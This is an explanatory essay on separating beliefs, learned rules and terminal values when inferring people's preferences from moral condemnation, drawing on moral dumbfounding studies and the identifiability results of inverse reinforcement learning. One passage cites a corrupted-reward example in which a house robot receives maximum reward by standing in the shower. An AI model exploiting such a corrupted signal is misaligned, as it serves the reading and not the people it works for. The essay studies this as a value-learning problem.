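# Separating Beliefs from Values When Inferring Preferences from Moral Condemnation

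## Why one condemnation can have several causes

Moral condemnation is a judgment that an act is morally wrong, whether or not the person judging gives a reason. What a person wants when she condemns an act depends on why she condemns it. She may believe that the act hurts someone, she may be applying a rule her parents taught her, or she may object to the act for its own sake. Someone who hears only "that's wrong" cannot tell which. This has long been a problem for people who want to serve others' preferences, such as friends and legislators, and it is now also a problem for engineers who build AI systems that learn what people value from what they do and say.

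### The story of Julie and Mark

Much of the research relies on one short story. Julie and Mark, a sister and brother on vacation from college, are traveling in France. Alone one night in a cabin by the sea, they decide that sex with each other might be fun. She already takes the pill, and he also uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide never to do it again, and keep it a secret, which brings them closer. Readers then judge whether it was all right for them to do this. The writer asks readers to accept the details about contraception, secrecy and closeness as facts. These stipulations are meant to remove every ordinary reason for saying that the act hurt someone.

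*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) describes interviews about the story with a final sample of thirty undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Each student worked through five tasks, which the philosopher Stephen Butterfill sets out in his lecture slides, *Moral Dumbfounding*. One was the story about the siblings, and another was about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a cadaver from the pathology lab where she works. In two others, the experimenter invited students to drink a glass of juice after dipping a sterilized cockroach in it, and to sell their souls for two dollars on a sheet of paper marked as not binding. The last was the Heinz dilemma, about a man who could save his dying wife by stealing a drug. The researchers used it as the comparison because they expected students to reason about it analytically.

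Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how the experimenter played devil's advocate. When students said that the siblings might have a deformed child, he pointed to the contraception. When they said that the relationship would suffer, he reminded them that the story ruled this out too. They looked for new arguments, got stuck, fidgeted and laughed nervously. Few changed their minds. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report from the manuscript that 20% of the students called the act OK at the start and 32% at the end, a difference of about four people in this small sample.

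The interviewers thought they had found moral dumbfounding, in which a person holds to a moral judgment while admitting to having no reason for it. The study is weaker than its fame suggests. It was never peer reviewed, and the 68% who still condemned the siblings at the end include everyone who persisted, whether or not they admitted to having no reason. McHugh (2018), in *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!”*, notes that the manuscript gives no count of students who qualified as dumbfounded. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, ran similar interviews with four stories and recorded admissions of having no reason at a rate of 17%, and bare declarations that the act is wrong at 9%. The more telling result from 2000 is that students made the fewest bare declarations about Heinz and significantly more about the siblings. So dumbfounding probably happens,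 but much less often than 68% of the time.

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, took the interviews as evidence that feeling drives the verdict and reasoning comes afterwards. On his account, a reader feels a flash of revulsion at the thought of incest and knows at once that it is wrong. When somebody asks her why, she argues like a lawyer defending a client, and she keeps her verdict even if she loses every argument. Haidt says explicitly that he is describing how people judge, not how they ought to.

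Even if he is right, the helper's question remains unanswered. A flash of feeling could be a quick recognition of danger to the siblings, a residue of childhood teaching, or an expression of something the reader cares about deeply. In any of these cases, a student could end the interview saying that she just knows it is wrong.

### Three explanations of the same answer

A student may condemn sex between siblings because of a harm belief, a factual belief that an act hurts someone or is likely to. She thinks it wrecks families, and the assurance that Julie and Mark feel closer does not convince her. Royzman and colleagues found that readers often doubted the story in this way. Once the experimenter rules out talk of harm, she has nothing left to say, but she still objects for the same reason. If she truly came to believe that nobody suffered, she would stop objecting, because she wants people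 like the siblings to be all right. Someone acting on her behalf should therefore check the facts. If she is right about the harm, the helper should prevent it. If she is wrong, the helper should tell her so and leave the siblings alone, since stopping them would not get her anything she cares about.

Some condemnations that don't appear to be about harm still rest on a belief that someone is harmed. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) recalls interviews that the anthropologist Richard Shweder held in India and the United States. His Brahmin respondents condemned a son who eats chicken shortly after his father's death. To an outsider this sounds like a dietary rule, but people there thought the meal kept the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, which would be a grave injury to him. The respondents also talked about polluting the soul and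 defiling the body, so injury may not have been their whole objection. The case also shows why the advice to correct false beliefs can be hard to follow. A helper who doubts that chicken affects souls may have no evidence that a believer would accept, and ignoring the prohibition would replace the believer's picture of the world with the helper's.

The harm beliefs people state may also not be the cause of their condemnation. People who think that life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues interpreted this as a factual belief shaping a moral judgment. Haidt replied that the correlation fits just as well if people recoil from abortion first and then adopt the belief about conception to justify themselves. Correcting the belief would not change the judgment of someone who reasoned this way, because they would look for another belief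 to support it.

A learned rule is a prohibition that a person acquired by teaching or experience and applies without working out the consequences in the particular case. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain dumbfounding this way in *Just wrong?*. They argue that people sort acts into right and wrong so often that it becomes automatic, and that they sort taboo acts without discussion. They cite a committee of the Scottish parliament that took less than a minute in January 2016 to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. Someone who has only ever heard incest called wrong, without further discussion, has had little occasion to learn why.

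Such a person may change her judgment if she learns something new about the rule, but not if she learns that the siblings are fine. Astuti and Bloch, who did long fieldwork in Madagascar, describe food taboos that people there inherit from their ancestors. Adults see nothing inherently wrong with eating pork, but they think it is wrong to disobey the ancestors who forbade it. Fifteen adults heard a story about an abandoned baby who grows up among people ignorant of his birth family's taboos, and 80% of them said that those taboos would not affect him. Most of them, then, thought the prohibition did not apply because the child had never been taught it, and not because of any effects of eating pork.

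A helper dealing with a learned rule should ask what the rule is for. The Malagasy food taboos express respect for ancestors, so the helper should serve that respect. An American student's rule against incest may exist to prevent inherited disease and family strain. If she learned that neither threatened Julie and Mark, she might soften her judgment, or she might answer that the rule protects families only as long as nobody questions it case by case. The second answer is close to rule utilitarianism, and Royzman and colleagues complain that the interview left no room for it because the experimenter accepted only harm in the case at hand as a reason. Until the helper knows which answer she would give, it makes sense to follow the rule in familiar cases and be slow to extend it to new cases that don't serve its purpose.

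Another student would still condemn the siblings after learning every fact and the history of every rule. Her objection reflects a terminal value, something a person cares about for its own sake, so proof that Julie and Mark are happy is irrelevant to her. A helper who talks her out of the objection has changed her preference instead of serving it. It is better to count the act as a real loss to her and weigh that against what other people want, including Julie and Mark.

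Her failure to give reasons is poor evidence against this explanation. David Hume, whom Haidt quotes, held that reason can never account for the ultimate ends of human action. People asked why they mind being in pain quickly run out of answers. If an interviewer keeps asking why, a person with a terminal value will run out of answers too, as will a person following a rule that nobody ever explained.

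One person's condemnation can also have several of these causes at once. Participants in earlier studies by Royzman's group regularly mixed predictions of emotional harm with appeals to the taboo itself. The Malagasy villagers whom Astuti and Bloch know regard incest as inherently wrong and also expect it to ruin crops, overturn canoes and kill children, even when the couple did not know they were kin. The villagers cannot say how incest does this. Astuti and Bloch think this is because they sense that incest attacks kinship as such. *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, a published reply, disputes that explanation. Either way, a person can believe very strongly that an act causes harm without being able to explain how.

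### Disgust, and whether an aversion is a value

Disgust might produce a condemnation without help from beliefs, rules or values, and Haidt's flash of revulsion can naturally be read this way. Haidt cites a study that he and two colleagues ran in Brazil and the United States with stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. How much it would bother people to watch the act predicted their condemnation better than what they said about harm. In earlier work by Royzman et al. (2011) on sibling incest and spitting at the dinner table, thoughts of harm, not negative feeling, were the best predictor. People who are easily disgusted in general were also not significantly harsher on Julie and Mark. This result does not rule out Haidt's account, because a general tendency toward disgust is different from a burst of disgust at one particular story, but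 it does make it hard to attribute the condemnation to squeamishness alone.

The cockroach task illustrates a bare aversion. A student can refuse the juice even if she knows the insect was sterile and doesn't think drinking it would be immoral. A helper has a reason to count the refusal as part of what she wants, since she would find drinking the juice unpleasant and would rather avoid it. But she might also be glad to lose the reaction, in which case it looks more like a fear of flying than a value. Acting on a moral condemnation is closer to forbidding other people to drink the juice, which is a much bigger step than sparing her the glass.

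Philosophers disagree about how much authority such reactions deserve. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, draws on neuroscience that treats emotion as a flexible learning system. If that is right, an unexplained aversion may carry information that a person learned from experience but cannot put into words. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* responds that even if an intuition comes from sophisticated learning, we still need to give reasons for trusting it. A blog post, *Psychologists Mangle Philosophy* (2008), makes a related complaint that Haidt and Björklund overreach when they draw conclusions about moral truth from the psychology of gut reactions. More data on disgust would not settle this dispute, because deciding whether an aversion counts as a value or an error requires a normative assumption that observation cannot supply.

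### Inferring a goal from behavior

People often infer goals from behavior. In an example from Royzman and colleagues, Bernie offers his officemate Cassie a can of tuna. She declines because she eats only dolphin-free tuna and the can has no such label. Anyone watching would conclude that she wants to protect dolphins. Bernie then explains that the can holds skipjack, a fish that dolphins do not associate with, but she still says no. She may doubt his research or have a private rule against gifts from officemates, or it may just not feel right to her.

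Bernie is a value learner here, a person or AI system that infers what people want from what they do and say. Computer scientists call the task of inferring an agent's goals from its observed behavior inverse reinforcement learning, and their terms apply to people as well as machines. Cassie's policy is what she would do in every situation. Her reward function expresses what she wants in numbers, say minus 100 for a dead dolphin and plus 1 for a free lunch. Her planner is whatever turns those numbers into behavior, including her biases and false beliefs. A decomposition is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy.

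Cassie may have refused because she cares strongly about dolphins and has a low opinion of Bernie's research. Or she may be indifferent to dolphins and dislike gifts at work, and have used the dolphins as a polite excuse. Bernie could get some evidence about which is right by having a stranger offer her the same can. Cassie's reward function is identifiable if the available data, under the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even a complete policy and a preference for simple explanations are not enough for that. The same problem arises with the condemnation of Julie and Mark. A false belief about harm belongs in the planner, and a terminal value belongs in the reward function. A learned rule is troublesome largely because it could go in either.

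A value learner can still narrow down the causes of a condemnation. It first puts the candidate causes into one model, so that each yields a definite prediction. It then measures what people believe about harm, since readers may not believe what a scenario stipulates, and tests by experiment whether changing that belief changes the condemnation. If a person still objects after the belief changes, the objection may come from a rule or from a terminal value. To tell which, the learner has to ask where the prohibition came from and when the person would give it up. Finally, it must choose its normative assumptions openly and act under the uncertainty that remains.

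## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from errors

Bernie could learn more about Cassie by watching what she does with other cans from other people. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann ask how much an observer like Bernie would know if he could predict what she would do in every situation she might ever face. They assume this complete knowledge from the start, so a shortage of data cannot explain their negative result.

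### Policies, planners and rewards

The paper's model has a set of states, a finite list of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state comes next after each action. A policy π assigns an action to every state, and a reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of state and action. A planner p is a function from reward functions to policies, so p(R) is what someone with planner p would do if she wanted R. A pair (p, R) is a decomposition of π if p(R) = π, and the paper calls such a pair compatible with π.

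People's explanations of their judgments are also behavior. When an experimenter asks a student why she condemns Julie and Mark, her answer is an action in a state, so her complete policy already includes every answer she could give to such questions. If she says she cares only about harm, the observer still has to decide whether she is honest and understands her own values, and both are questions about her planner.

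Theorem 1 of the paper has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For every planner that can produce π, there is a reward function from which it does so. The second part is true by the meaning of "can produce". The first is true because a planner can return π for every reward function, including R. So Cassie's complete behavior is compatible with her loving dolphins, hating them, or caring only about the color of the can.

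Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call this proof trivial. It works because nothing so far excludes a planner that has no connection with what the person wants. To exclude it, the observer needs a view about which planners people are likely to have. The probability of seeing a policy, given a reward function, is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. Without the last term, P(p), the sum has no value, and the observer cannot even begin to compare reward functions. The authors see here a case of Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

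### A person who condemns one act and permits another

Suppose Nora sits on a panel and her verdict decides whether an act goes ahead. Act A is sex between siblings in the circumstances of Julie and Mark. Act B is sex between two unrelated friends in the same circumstances. She condemns A and permits B, and these two verdicts are her whole policy π.

A sensible account of her is that she wants harmless acts to go ahead but falsely believes that A does damage. Both acts are in fact harmless, so her reward function R gives +1 for permitting either one and −1 for condemning it. Her planner p returns the higher-scoring verdict on B but, because of her false belief, the lower-scoring verdict on A. Applying p to R gives π, as required.

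The paper describes three other planner-reward pairs that fit any policy π, and calls them degenerate. The first combines the indifferent planner p_π, which always returns π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second combines the greedy planner p_g, which returns the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The third negates both parts of the second, so the anti-greedy planner −p_g returns the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −R_π gives −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

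The same trick works on the sensible pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel in −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So if (p, R) is compatible with Nora's behavior, (−p, −R) is too. The second pair describes a person who wants the exact opposite of what the first person wants and errs where the first person does not.

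| Pair | What the planner returns | Condemn A | Permit A | Condemn B | Permit B | Verdicts that would serve Nora best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Better-scoring verdict on B, worse-scoring on A | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Permit both |
| (p_π, 0) | π, for every reward function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| (p_g, R_π) | Highest-scoring verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Condemn A, permit B |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Lowest-scoring verdict | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Permit A, condemn B |
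| (−p, −R) | Better-scoring verdict on A, worse-scoring on B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Condemn both |

All five rows predict the same two verdicts from Nora, but the recommendations in the last column cover every combination of verdicts the panel could reach.

### How badly a helper could do

If a helper takes over Nora's seat and tries to give her what she wants, the helper's regret is the gap between the best score anyone could have achieved under her true reward function and the score the helper achieves. The bound on this regret comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots with unreliable reward sensors. In one of its examples, a house robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited the sensor, but if sensors can fail in any way, the shower reading may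 be correct and the reading for baking cakes may be wrong. The robot cannot tell which reading is wrong.

Everitt and colleagues proved that under such complete ignorance, every policy h that the robot might follow satisfies

max over R of Regret(h, R) ≥ ½ × max over h′ and R of Regret(h′, R).

In the worst case, then, every policy has at least half the regret of the worst possible policy. To prove this in Nora's case, let M and m be the best and worst achievable scores on the reward function where the gap between them is widest. If the helper scores v on this function, its regret is M − v. If every reward's sign is reversed, the helper scores −v and the best achievable score is −m, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. By Theorem 1, both reward functions are compatible with everything Nora does, so watching her can't rule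 out the one with the larger regret.

With two verdicts worth up to one point each way, M is 2, m is −2 and the largest possible regret is 4. Any helper risks a regret of at least 2. A helper that tosses a coin over each act never exceeds 2 on average, while one that settles on any fixed pair of verdicts risks the full 4. That coin tossing does best by this measure shows how little the bound assumes. The paper's introduction refers to near-maximal regret, but the theorem establishes only half the maximum, and only for the least favorable reward function. A helper that assigns a very low probability to Nora wanting the opposite of what a sensible person would want can expect a much smaller loss.

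The result was also not new. An anonymous NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* pointed out that the bound was already in the work on corrupted rewards, where the unknown was a sensor fault instead of a planner. The reviewer thought the claim about simplicity was the new and important part.

### Milder ambiguities, and which of them more data can cure

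Inverse reinforcement learning has older known ambiguities than this one, and most of them are less serious. For example, adding 5 to every number in a reward function, or doubling them all, does not change the best course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes does not change either. That is right for a helper who serves one person, but a helper who weighs Nora's wishes against Julie's and Mark's needs a common scale, since doubling Nora's numbers would double the weight of her wishes. Even unlimited observation of Nora's behavior would not provide that scale.

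Shaping is less obvious. Take a commuter who walks home through a park. Add one point to everything she does while she is in the park, and subtract the same point, slightly discounted for delay, from every step that takes her into it. Whatever route she considers, the additions and subtractions cancel, apart from a bonus that depends only on where she starts. Her comparisons between routes come out as before, and so does her behavior. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes the general form as

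r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

where r is the original reward, s the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, β the discount factor and Φ any bounded function of the state. The total value of every action available in s rises by the same Φ(s), and choices depend only on differences between actions. Kang also sets out the converse, which Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002: if the observer knows the planner, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states, shaping is the only ambiguity left.

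Observing behavior in more environments can resolve this ambiguity. The subtracted term uses the old probabilities of ending up in the park. If the council reroutes the path so that a step no longer leads into the park, the altered reward function still penalizes that step as if it did. The two reward functions then predict different walks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward function up to a constant.

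Economists often address this problem differently, by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known in advance. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher could look up. Kang calls this assumption a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous. Rawat and Rust's view is more convincing for anyone who wants to predict behavior under changed conditions, because a wrong figure for the known action can spoil the forecast even when the model fits past behavior perfectly. They point out that an analyst can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Such a reward fits any behavior without explaining it, much like the reward function R_π, which rewards Nora for acting as she does.

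All of these cures assume that the observer already knows the planner. The usual assumptions are that people choose the best option apart from some random noise, and that they have rational expectations, meaning that their beliefs match the true probabilities. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because of a false belief about harm violates the second assumption. Rawat and Rust note that an observer can instead assume what people want and infer what they believe. In a study of professional tennis, the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and with some further restrictions they could estimate what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. An observer who knows either the beliefs or the wants can infer the other from behavior, but behavior alone doesn't reveal both. The next section shows how a belief and the weight attached to it can trade off against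 each other.

When the planner is unknown, new environments don't help in the same way. Suppose the panel gives Nora a third case, again about siblings, but with proof that they are still happy ten years later. Her verdict would rule out some hypotheses. If she condemns them, for instance, it can't be true that she condemns siblings only when she has no proof of their happiness. But her verdict would not rule out the indifferent planner, because whatever she decides, there is a planner that returns the longer list of verdicts regardless of her values. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has already seen all the cases and still can't separate values from errors.

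### Why a preference for simple explanations does not settle it

Most people at first find the degenerate pairs silly. Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts, is a natural way to make that objection precise. In other fields, it does make learning possible despite theorems of this kind. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but scientists can choose among them because they favor the smooth ones.

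Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument about the degenerate pairs has two steps.

A program can compute the policy π from any compatible planner p and reward function R by applying p to R. That takes one short extra instruction, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant. Therefore, no compatible pair can have a much shorter description than the policy itself.

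A program that has the policy π can also build each degenerate pair with a short extra instruction. For (p_π, 0), the instruction is to return π and ignore the input. For (p_g, R_π), it is to assign a reward of 1 to whatever π prescribes and then choose the action with the highest reward. So K(p_π, 0) is at most K(π) plus a small constant, and the same bound holds for the other two pairs.

These steps show that the degenerate pairs are at most some constant c longer than the shortest compatible pair (Proposition 7). The length of (−p, −R) is also within c of the length of (p, R), because inserting two minus signs takes little code (Proposition 8). If the shortest program for Nora's behavior were a billion bits long, an extra hundred bits for a degenerate pair would be negligible.

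Other measures of simplicity also fail. Penalizing slow programs does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy does. Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails because (p_π, 0) has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that uses the indifferent planner in half of the situations and the greedy one in the rest.

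These propositions prove less than the paper's title suggests. They show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not where the sensible pair ranks. It might be the simplest of all. Closeness is also a weak notion here, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. If the sensible pair were shorter by a hundred bits out of a billion, it would be more probable by a factor of 2 to the power of 100. The NeurIPS reviewer made the related complaint that the number of pairs that count as nearly simplest grows exponentially with the constant, which had no upper limit in the submitted version.

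Closing this gap requires the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the policy. In the submitted version, this followed from an assumption that the reviewer called strong and unjustified, though the authors' response led the reviewer to raise the score. A later version labels it Conjecture 9 and gives three supporting arguments, which the paper describes as mostly qualitative.

One argument is that human error is intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner must explain how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A second argument is that sorting behavior into wants and mistakes requires judgments that the behavior alone doesn't settle. American and Indian respondents explain the same conduct in systematically different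 ways. People also disagree about which choices in a gambling puzzle are rational, and some change their minds when an experimenter argues with them. A third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes and have not found one.

### The comparison with physics

Critics have objected that the same reasoning would also defeat Occam's razor in physics. Let E be the whole history of the universe. Physicists look for laws L and initial conditions C that together produce it, so that L(C) = E. This problem has degenerate solutions too. C could be an empty void, with the single law that E happens, or C could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. Both solutions are barely longer than the shortest description of E. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated, they contain information that the bare history lacks, and physicists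 have searched for them for centuries without finishing. Every argument for Conjecture 9 therefore has a counterpart in physics, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

The constructive side of the objection is that the shortest program for a person's behavior may be one that represents what she wants and how she pursues it. If so, every degenerate pair contains the sensible pair, because it has to generate π somehow, and is slightly longer as a result. The complexity of human bias is no evidence against this, since human behavior is just as complex. Nor is it a problem that the sensible pair carries more information than the policy, because any particular way of generating the policy does too.

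Armstrong and Mindermann's best available answer is that one can compute from the sensible pair how far the person falls short of her own goals in each situation. The degenerate pairs imply only that she never errs or that she errs equally at every step. A program that contains both the policy and this detailed record of errors should be longer than one that contains the policy alone, unless some short procedure can derive the errors from the policy. Nobody has found such a procedure, but whether one exists is the point in dispute, so this answer leaves Conjecture 9 plausible but unproven.

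*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, gives a different reply. It describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favor Einstein's theory over this one, but that doesn't matter for prediction, because an engineer who believes in the angels builds the same satellites. Evidence also can't distinguish between preferences that predict the same behavior, but the choice between them matters because someone will act on it. In the discussion below the post, one commenter imagines an AI that sees a person drink coffee every morning. The AI might conclude that she would rather not need coffee and is making a mistake. It might similarly conclude that she wants heroin, since she would probably seek it out after trying it, and that her mistake is not having tried it.

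Commenters on the original objection stressed the distinction between prediction and counterfactuals. Predicting Nora requires only π, and predicting the universe requires only E. Splitting either into parts is useful when people ask what would have happened otherwise. If the only law of nature is that E happens, then publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing, because E would have happened anyway. The commenters are right that physics and psychology are alike on this point.

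Physicists have more evidence for separating laws from conditions than an observer has for separating a person's planner from their reward function. The same laws have acted on different conditions countless times, and experimenters can arrange more cases. A law that merely lists events predicts poorly when someone sets up an arrangement that is not on the list. With a person, the observer sees one planner applied to one reward function. Nobody can give Nora different values, leave her way of thinking unchanged, and see what she does. Comparing her with other people would help if they all shared a planner and differed only in their values, or if they shared values and differed in their beliefs, but the observer would have to assume this because their behavior doesn't show it.

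The critics are therefore right about Conjecture 9, which remains unproved, but this weakens the paper less than it might seem. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest by a hundred bits, no observation of Nora's behavior could change that lead, so the choice of pair would depend entirely on how the observer measured length. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could design a programming language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they also say that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable one. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) proves that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each of them some probability is a simplicity prior for some code, to within a factor of two. The code gives probable hypotheses short codewords and improbable ones long codewords. An observer who relies on simplicity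 to identify Nora's values therefore makes a substantive assumption about her by choosing the code.

The shortest account of a human being may also contain no planner or reward function. It may instead have many parts, some of which look like wants, some like habits, and many in between. People would then have to decide which parts a helper should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on, and they couldn't settle this by comparing the lengths of accounts.

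### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has found the same obstacle in narrower settings where the observer assumes a lot about the planner. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses among options with fixed but unknown success rates. She learns from her results in the standard rational way, except that she misperceives some of them. She correctly registers a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that succeeds at rate μ therefore appears to her to succeed at rate uμ + v(1 − μ). With u at 0.9 and v at 0.3, options that succeed 50% and 20% of the time appear to succeed 60% and 42% of the time. Her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of a user who perceives every result correctly and whose options really do succeed at 60% and 42%. An observer who sees only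 the choices can only guess which of the two users she is, however long he watches. In the same way, a person who overestimates the harm in sibling incest may behave just like someone who judges the harm accurately in a world where it does more harm.

Biechy and colleagues also show when intervention helps. A user with confirmation bias explains away an option's failures more readily the more she trusts it. To test for this bias, the experimenter rigs her favorite option to fail many times in a row. An unbiased user abandons the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it. If the user was confident enough in the option beforehand, a finite run of failures can distinguish the two cases with as small a chance of error as the experimenter likes. The test can fail for a fixed misperception. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success registers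 the rigged failures exactly as an unbiased user does. It is still unknown whether prolonged observation without intervention could ever reveal confirmation bias.

This is encouraging for the approach of telling people that Julie and Mark were not harmed and seeing how they respond. But the test works because the model contains only two kinds of user, both of whom want the option to succeed. Some people who condemn the siblings may object to the act itself, regardless of its consequences. They would keep condemning it however much evidence they saw that no one was harmed, and their behavior would look just like that of someone who explains the evidence away.

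Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines the comparisons used to train language models, in which a person picks the better of two answers. Standard methods take a near-even split to mean the answers are about equally good. Xing's model also accounts for limited attention. In it, the log-odds of choosing one answer equal η + βΔ, where Δ is how much better that answer would seem on full reflection, β is how much attention the difference gets, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. Log-odds of 0.2 could come from a small difference that gets full attention (Δ = 0.2, β = 1, η = 0), from a difference ten times as large that people barely notice (Δ = 2, β = 0.1, η = 0), or from a worse answer that the default favors (Δ = −1, β = 0.1, η = 0.3). Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate the three quantities, and that more data or a richer model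 of rewards would not help. Other kinds of measurement might help, since response times in a data set on visual judgments carried information about the size of the difference that the choices did not.

More optimistic results depend on mistakes that fade. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers an observer trying to infer the goals of someone who is still learning to act well. The paper assumes either that the learner's average shortfall shrinks toward zero or that she settles into nearly optimal behavior with some random noise. Under these assumptions, it proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible for others. A belief that incest always wrecks families need not fade like this, because people who avoid the subject rarely see evidence against it.

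Real observers also know less than the one in Theorem 1, since they have seen only part of the policy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this case. Behavior leaves both an agent's goals and its beliefs about how the world works uncertain, which limits what anyone can predict about its choices under new conditions.

### Where beliefs, values and rules belong

Each degenerate pair exaggerates an ordinary explanation of condemnation, which makes it less far-fetched than it first appears. The greedy planner with R_π describes a person for whom every verdict is a terminal value, even a slip of the tongue. The indifferent planner with a zero reward function describes a person who recites rules and wants nothing. Real people are mixtures, so the observer must decide whether to attribute each piece of behavior to the planner or to the reward function.

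In the sensible account of Nora, her false belief about harm is part of the planner. Theorem 1 equally allows an account in which she makes no mistake and her reward function rewards condemning siblings. The reason to reject this second account is the conviction that acting on wrong information is an error, not a preference. That conviction is a normative assumption, which is easy to overlook because almost everyone shares it.

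A terminal value goes into the reward function. If Nora objects to incest as such, condemning A really scores +1 and her planner is working well. Examining her brain might help distinguish a terminal value from a false belief, just as reading a poker player's program could reveal whether the player wants money or romance. But someone would still have to decide which brain process counts as wanting.

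A learned rule can go into either the planner or the reward function. If it is in the planner, Nora cares about harm and uses a shortcut: condemn siblings without looking further, and otherwise return the best-scoring verdict. The shortcut saves effort and usually serves her well, but a helper with time to examine the case should override it where it serves her badly. If the rule is in the reward function, following it is part of what she wants, as with the Malagasy food taboos, so the helper should keep to it even where it prevents no harm. Both versions of Nora condemn A and permit B, and both could give the same answers in an interview. If Nora learns where the rule came from and drops it, her behavior fits both the view that she has corrected an error and the view that she now wants something different.

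## Writing beliefs and values into one model

An observer who wants to get further than Armstrong and Mindermann's has to assume something about how a person's beliefs, rules and values combine into a verdict. The simplest useful assumption is that they add up:

C = p·h + r + v

Here C is how strongly Nora, the panel member, condemns what Julie and Mark did, on a scale from 0 to 10. She gives probability p to the act hurting someone, and h is the weight she would give that harm if she were sure of it. Any learned rule against the act has force r, and v is her terminal objection to the act itself. Nora's planner contains p, her reward function contains h and v, and r could belong to either.

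The formula is crude. A taboo may lead people to take a given harm more seriously, in which case some terms should be multiplied instead of added. Also, h depends both on how bad Nora expects the harm to be and on how much she minds it. Her h might be high because she expects lifelong trauma, or because she expects a few awkward family dinners and finds even that intolerable. Facts could change her mind about the trauma but probably not about the dinners. Still, the formula is good enough to show which measurements would help an observer.

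### One rating, many explanations

Suppose Nora gives the act a 6. Here are five sets of values that produce this rating, with the ratings they imply if she comes to think harm is less likely.

| What drives the rating | p | h | r | v | Rating now | Rating if p falls to 0.3 | Rating if p falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm she thinks likely | 0.75 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Harm she thinks less likely but minds more | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
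| A learned rule | any | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A terminal objection | any | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A mixture | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5.2 | 4 |

Fully reassuring Nora would show whether her rating depends on harm, but not whether h is 8 or 10, since the rating would drop to 0 either way. Partial reassurance could in principle distinguish the two values, but the predicted ratings would differ by only 0.6 points, which the noise in one person's ratings could easily hide. The difference matters if a helper later faces an act that certainly hurts someone, because Nora would want more done to prevent it if h is 10 than if h is 8.

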